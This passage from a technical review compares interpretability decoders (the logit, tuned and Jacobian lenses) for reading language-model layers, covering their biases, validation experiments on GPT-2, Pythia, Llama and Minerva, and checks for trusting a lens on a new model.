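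The lens also affects how well researchers can edit a model. In the toxicity experiment on OPT 125M, switching off ten neurons chosen with the tuned lens worked about as well as switching off twenty chosen with the logit lens. But neither lens helped on the other four models, so a better decoder isn't enough when the edit doesn't suit the model.

Some published conclusions depend mainly on the tuned lens. Gupta and colleagues used it to find the layer at which a model's final prediction first reaches the top rank. In Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, determiners such as "the" reached the top rank around layer 5 on average, and nouns, verbs and adjectives around layer 20. Gupta and colleagues conclude that tokens that are easier to predict need fewer layers.

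However, the tuned lens gives common words as its top guess at most early layers. A decoder that always printed "the" would be right from the first layer whenever the model's final prediction was "the", and it would never be right about a noun. Part of the difference between determiners and nouns could therefore come from the lens's default guesses. Comparing how early "the" reaches the top rank when it is the final prediction and when it is not would help show how much of the difference comes from these defaults.

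### The cost of a trained correction

For GPT-2 XL, a tuned lens has 48 matrices of 1,600 by 1,600 numbers, or about 123 million numbers in total, which is about 8% of the model's size. An alternative is to learn a new unembedding matrix for each layer, but such a matrix needs a column for every vocabulary token. In BLOOM 560M, each would be about 245 times as large as a tuned lens matrix. Belrose and colleagues report that this approach needed many more training steps and larger batches, and often gave worse perplexity.

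Training uses gradient descent with momentum and a learning rate that falls steadily over the 250 steps. The rate starts at 1.0, or at 0.25 if the decoder keeps the model's last layer. Researchers can often skip training because Belrose and colleagues released trained lenses for commonly used models. Gupta and colleagues used these lenses for all four models they studied.

The lens's transfer from LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B suggests that a fine-tuned model may not need its own lens. But this is one pair of models, and heavier fine-tuning could change the layers more. *Silent Dissent* is more cautious. The public J-lens for Gemma came from the base model, so the researchers fitted a new one to the instruction-tuned model and kept the public one as a secondary reading.

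### Does a trained lens add something the model does not use?

A trained map could pick up information that a layer contains but later layers ignore. It could also turn a vector with no useful content into a sensible-looking answer.

Belrose and colleagues showed that the second risk is real. They decoded directions taken from the weights of a small Pythia model, then used word vectors from a separate model to score how closely related the top tokens were in meaning. As a control, they decoded shuffled weights, which should contain nothing meaningful. The scores below are for one set of directions from the attention weights.

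| Decoder | Real weights | Shuffled weights | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 0.1164 | 0.0695 | 0.0469 |
| Tuned lens | 0.1667 | 0.1157 | 0.0510 |

The tuned lens raises the score for the real weights by 0.050 and the score for the shuffled weights by 0.046, so nearly all of the apparent improvement has nothing to do with what the model learned. One possible cause is the tuned lens's constant, which pushes every decoding towards the same tokens. In Belrose and colleagues' own numbers, the difference between real and shuffled weights is larger with the tuned lens in five of eight comparisons and smaller in three, although they write that it is consistently larger.

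The strongest evidence against the objection is the erasure test on Pythia 410M. To run it, Belrose and colleagues needed to know which directions in the residual stream the lens relies on. They defined the influence of a direction $v$ on a decoder $f$ as

$$\sigma(v; f) = \mathbb{E}_h\left[D_{KL}\big(f(h)\,\|\,f(r(h,v))\big)\right]$$

Here $r(h,v)$ erases the direction $v$ by setting the vector's component along it to its average over the dataset. Setting the component to zero could do damage even if it carries no information about the text, because a model may rely on its constant value. They searched for the direction with the most influence on the tuned lens, then for the most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. They then erased each direction inside the model and measured how much the model's own output changed.

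The two effects were strongly correlated, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small effect on the model. Such directions should have appeared if the lens relied heavily on information that the model ignores. Some directions affected the model but hardly affected the lens, so the lens may miss information that the model uses.

A lens that has memorized word pairs could still pass the erasure test. Suppose the tuned lens's matrix has learned that "York" often follows "New", and the model's later layers compute the same association. Erasing the direction for "New" would change both the lens's output and the model's, so the lens would pass even though the layer contained no prediction. Belrose and colleagues also ran their causal tests only on Pythia models, which the logit lens reads fairly well. The tuned lens has more to correct in GPT-Neo and BLOOM, so the same test would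 be more informative there.

Gupta and colleagues reported further checks in a paper first released in October 2025. In Pythia 6.9B, the tuned lens's average probability for each token closely matched the average in the model's final output. This shows that the tuned lens has low bias, but a decoder that always output that average, whatever the layer contained, would pass the same check.

They also argue that because each map has the same training objective, training would have made the lens favour common words at every layer or not at all, but common words dominate only in early layers. However, the objective rewards predicting common words mainly when the layer lacks the information for a better prediction, so this pattern fits their explanation and the alternative equally well. Their retraining with less weight on "the" is stronger evidence.

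Their most useful check used two prompts and no lens. One prompt was a sentiment question, to be answered "positive" or "negative", and the other was a multiple-choice question, to be answered A, B, C or D. They copied the vector at the answer position from one layer of the sentiment prompt into the same layer of the multiple-choice prompt. The model still answered with a letter when the vector came from an early layer, but from a certain depth onwards it answered "positive" or "negative".

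Gupta and colleagues then used the tuned lens to estimate the same depth, taking the first layer at which the valid options held all the top ranks. The two depths matched well in GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 2 7B. In Llama 3 8B, the tuned lens gave too late a layer, partly because it ranked "neutral", which was not an option, among the top tokens. These results support the tuned lens in three model families, but its estimate can still be wrong for a newer Llama model.

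Even an accurate tuned lens can hide intermediate steps, because it is trained to produce the final answer at every layer. Wendler and colleagues avoided it for this reason. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that the tuned lens skips such steps more than the logit lens does. For a model family that the logit lens reads well, omitting the tuned lens's correction can therefore be an advantage.

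### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, estimates how a layer's vector affects what the model says later. Anthropic researchers introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They take the vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ and calculate how a small change to it would alter the last layer's vector, both at the same position and at every later position $t'$. This gives a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, for each pair of positions. They average these matrices over all positions in a thousand prompts:

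$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t'\ge t,\,\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The method reads a layer by multiplying its vector by $J_\ell$, then applying the model's usual normalization and unembedding matrix. It needs no target to match, so no training objective favors producing the final answer early.

Because the average includes later positions, the J-lens shows which words a vector tends to make the model output at some point, not necessarily next. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the J-lens showed "halfway" and "done" at intermediate layers, although neither word was in the prompt or the answer. It showed the next token only in the last few layers. *Silent Alarm (2026)*, which uses the J-lens to compare how models recognize danger, therefore warns against reading the lens's output as a next-token prediction.

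Barez and colleagues note that the J-lens is most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5. Later readings mostly repeat the model's output. The J-lens shows only single tokens. If a word such as "photoperiodism" is split into several tokens, the lens may show "photo", which could also belong to many other words.

A single average may fit some texts badly, since a vector's effect depends on its context. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* therefore sorts each layer's vectors into eight groups and averages the derivatives within each group. The standard method also fails on models that run the same layers several times, according to *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens (2026)*. The lens worked on these models only after the researchers changed which later vector it predicts.

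The three-token example showed that the J-lens can't correct a fixed offset, and the general case shows what it leaves out. If $\bar h_\ell$ and $\bar h_L$ are the average vectors at layer $\ell$ and the last layer, the usual linear approximation of the later layers is

$$h_L \approx \bar h_L + J_\ell(h_\ell - \bar h_\ell) = J_\ell h_\ell + \underbrace{(\bar h_L - J_\ell \bar h_\ell)}_{\text{left out by the J-lens}}$$

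The omitted term is the same for every text, and the tuned lens can learn it as the constant $b_\ell$. When the term is large, the J-lens may give the wrong tokens too much weight on every text.

Among the models that the logit lens reads badly, the J-lens could help with BLOOM 560M and OPT 125M, because if later layers remove the input token from the residual stream, the derivatives should reflect this. It would help less with GPT-Neo if the logit lens reads that model badly because of a fixed offset that later layers subtract. These are predictions from the formula, and the comparisons below don't include any of these models.

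### Tests of the J-lens on GPT-2 and Minerva

The forum experiment that measured the effect of GPT-2's final shift mainly compared the J-lens with the logit lens. At each layer, it compared the ranks that the two lenses gave to the model's final top token. On GPT-2 small, the J-lens did worse at all 11 layers. Its median ranks were in the thousands in early layers, while the logit lens's stayed between 1 and 43. On GPT-2 medium, the J-lens did worse at 22 of 23 layers and practically tied at the other, where the ranks were 221 and 220.

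Several checks support the result. The experimenter confirmed that replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix reproduced the logit lens exactly, and that the calculated derivatives matched direct measurements to within about one part in a million. The first fit used only 30 sequences, compared with a thousand prompts in Anthropic's paper, but a second fit with 150 gave nearly the same result. *Silent Alarm* fitted its lenses on 100 prompts, and *Silent Dissent* used 100 sequences for Gemma, so 150 is not unusually few.

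But the experimenter was a self-described beginner who wrote a new version of the method with AI help and didn't run Anthropic's code. The result also depended heavily on how many positions at the start of each prompt were left out of the fitting. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* describes Anthropic's recipe as leaving out the first 16. In the forum experiment, the J-lens's average rank in early layers was 8,320 with none left out, 1,937 with 16 and 408 with 32. The J-lens still did worse at every layer, but its ranks were improving up to the last setting tried.

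The main measure also favors the logit lens. A reading such as "halfway" counts as a failure if the next token is "three", even if the model uses that concept. The experiment therefore included a fairer measure, the probability of each of the next five tokens. At layer 9 of GPT-2 small, the J-lens's log-probabilities were 8 to 9 nats lower than the logit lens's, which makes its probabilities thousands of times lower. The gap was smaller on GPT-2 medium, at 5 to 7.3 nats, although the post concludes that the J-lens falls further behind in the larger model.

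The missing constant may be part of the problem. After the experimenter subtracted the fixed scores that come from GPT-2's final shift, the J-lens's median rank at layer 0 of GPT-2 small was 40,992 out of 50,257. A random ordering would give about 25,000, so the J-lens ranked the right token worse than chance in most texts. GPT-2's vectors share large common components, and multiplying them by $J_\ell$ without adding the constant could cause this. Repeating the test with the constant added would take little work.

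The experiment is fairly good evidence that the J-lens is not better at reading the next token in small GPT-2 models. It provides little evidence about other model families, because the logit lens needs the least correction on GPT-2.

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked (2026)* found that the J-lens detected suppressed answers on slightly more prompts than the logit lens did in Minerva-7B, an open model for Italian and English. A suppressed answer is one that the model represents internally but does not output.

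| Depth in the model | J-lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| 0–35% | 14 | 12 |
| 35–61% | 23 | 20 |
| 61–94% | 25 | 21 |
| 94–100% | 17 | 15 |

The J-lens found more than the logit lens at every depth, but only by two to four prompts. Anthropic says its main advantage should be in earlier layers, where the logit lens gives uninterpretable output, but the largest gap here is at 61–94% depth. The extra detections are an improvement only if they are correct.

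### Checks before trusting a lens on a new model

The following checks need a few thousand positions from many separate texts. With 5,000 independent positions, an estimated percentage has a standard error of at most 0.7 points. Positions in the same text resemble each other, so a few long documents would give less reliable estimates.

You can check whether the lens is usable at a given layer by measuring the KL divergence from the model's final output to the lens's output. The lens should have a lower divergence than a constant decoder that always outputs the model's average distribution. If the constant decoder's divergence is 5 bits and the lens's is 9 bits at layer 10 and 3 bits at layer 20, the lens is usable at layer 20 but not at layer 10. A tuned lens should pass the same test, since a badly trained one can do worse than a uniform guess.

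A divergence cutoff is more reliable than choosing layers by eye because it would adapt to each model. *The Latin Substrate* (Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues, 2026) used the logit lens to study how Llama and Aya models convert words from one script to another. It limited the main analysis to the last ten layers because the readings there looked coherent in examples. Ten layers are nearly a third of Llama 3.1 8B but only an eighth of Llama 3.1 70B, so the same rule covers a much larger share of the smaller model.

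A reading with high divergence can still be useful, as Llama 2's intermediate "flower" shows. Researchers studying intermediate concepts should therefore use divergence to find suspicious layers, then test those layers on cases with known answers.

One can check whether the lens is repeating the input by counting how often its top guess is the current input token and comparing this with how often the model's final output repeats that token. If the lens does so much more often, removing the input token from the ranking shows whether the next candidates fit the text. In a model with untied embeddings, this count can miss traces of the input token that remain in the layer, so it helps to decode the layer with the input embedding matrix as well.

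**Token frequency.** A test of the lens should compare its ranks with those from a fixed list of tokens ordered by frequency, and count how many different top guesses it gives. In the forum experiment, keeping only the largest 1% of the entries in $J_\ell$ made the J-lens seem to beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. But it gave only nine different top guesses across all 60 prompts, and they were generic tokens such as commas and spaces. It ranked the right tokens higher because many of them were common, even though its guesses hardly depended on the text.

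**Known answers.** Prompts should have a clear, uncommon answer that doesn't appear in the prompt, so that neither frequency nor copying can produce it. The answer should also be a single token in the model's vocabulary. Gurgurov and colleagues used Llama 2 13B for their main example because Llama 3's tokenizer splits Devanagari characters into bytes, which makes the readings hard to follow.

One way to test which layers hold the answer in the residual stream is to copy a layer's vector into a different prompt, as Gupta and colleagues did, and check whether the model then gives the first prompt's answer. If it does from layer 15 onwards but the lens shows the answer only from layer 25, the lens misses it for ten layers. If the lens shows the answer at earlier layers than those where copying works, the lens itself may be supplying the answer, or later layers may be overwriting it.

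It helps to repeat the main analysis with a tuned lens as a second decoder. *Surrogate Fidelity (2026)*, which investigates when open models can explain closed ones, did this for its logit lens analysis on 100 prompts and found no significant change. The check used only one random seed and a few layers, but it makes the main result more credible. Agreement doesn't rule out every error, since both lenses use the same unembedding matrix and can only output tokens from the vocabulary.

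If the decoders disagree, intervening on the model is a better way to decide between them than choosing the more sensible output, because the tuned lens makes even shuffled weights look more meaningful. Gurgurov and colleagues treated their logit lens readings only as a sign of what could be decoded, and used other methods to look for the parts of the model that choose the script. In Llama 3.1 8B, they replaced the activity of five attention heads during a Latin-script prompt with activity from the same prompt in Devanagari. When they did this at every generated token, the output switched to Devanagari for every prompt they tested.
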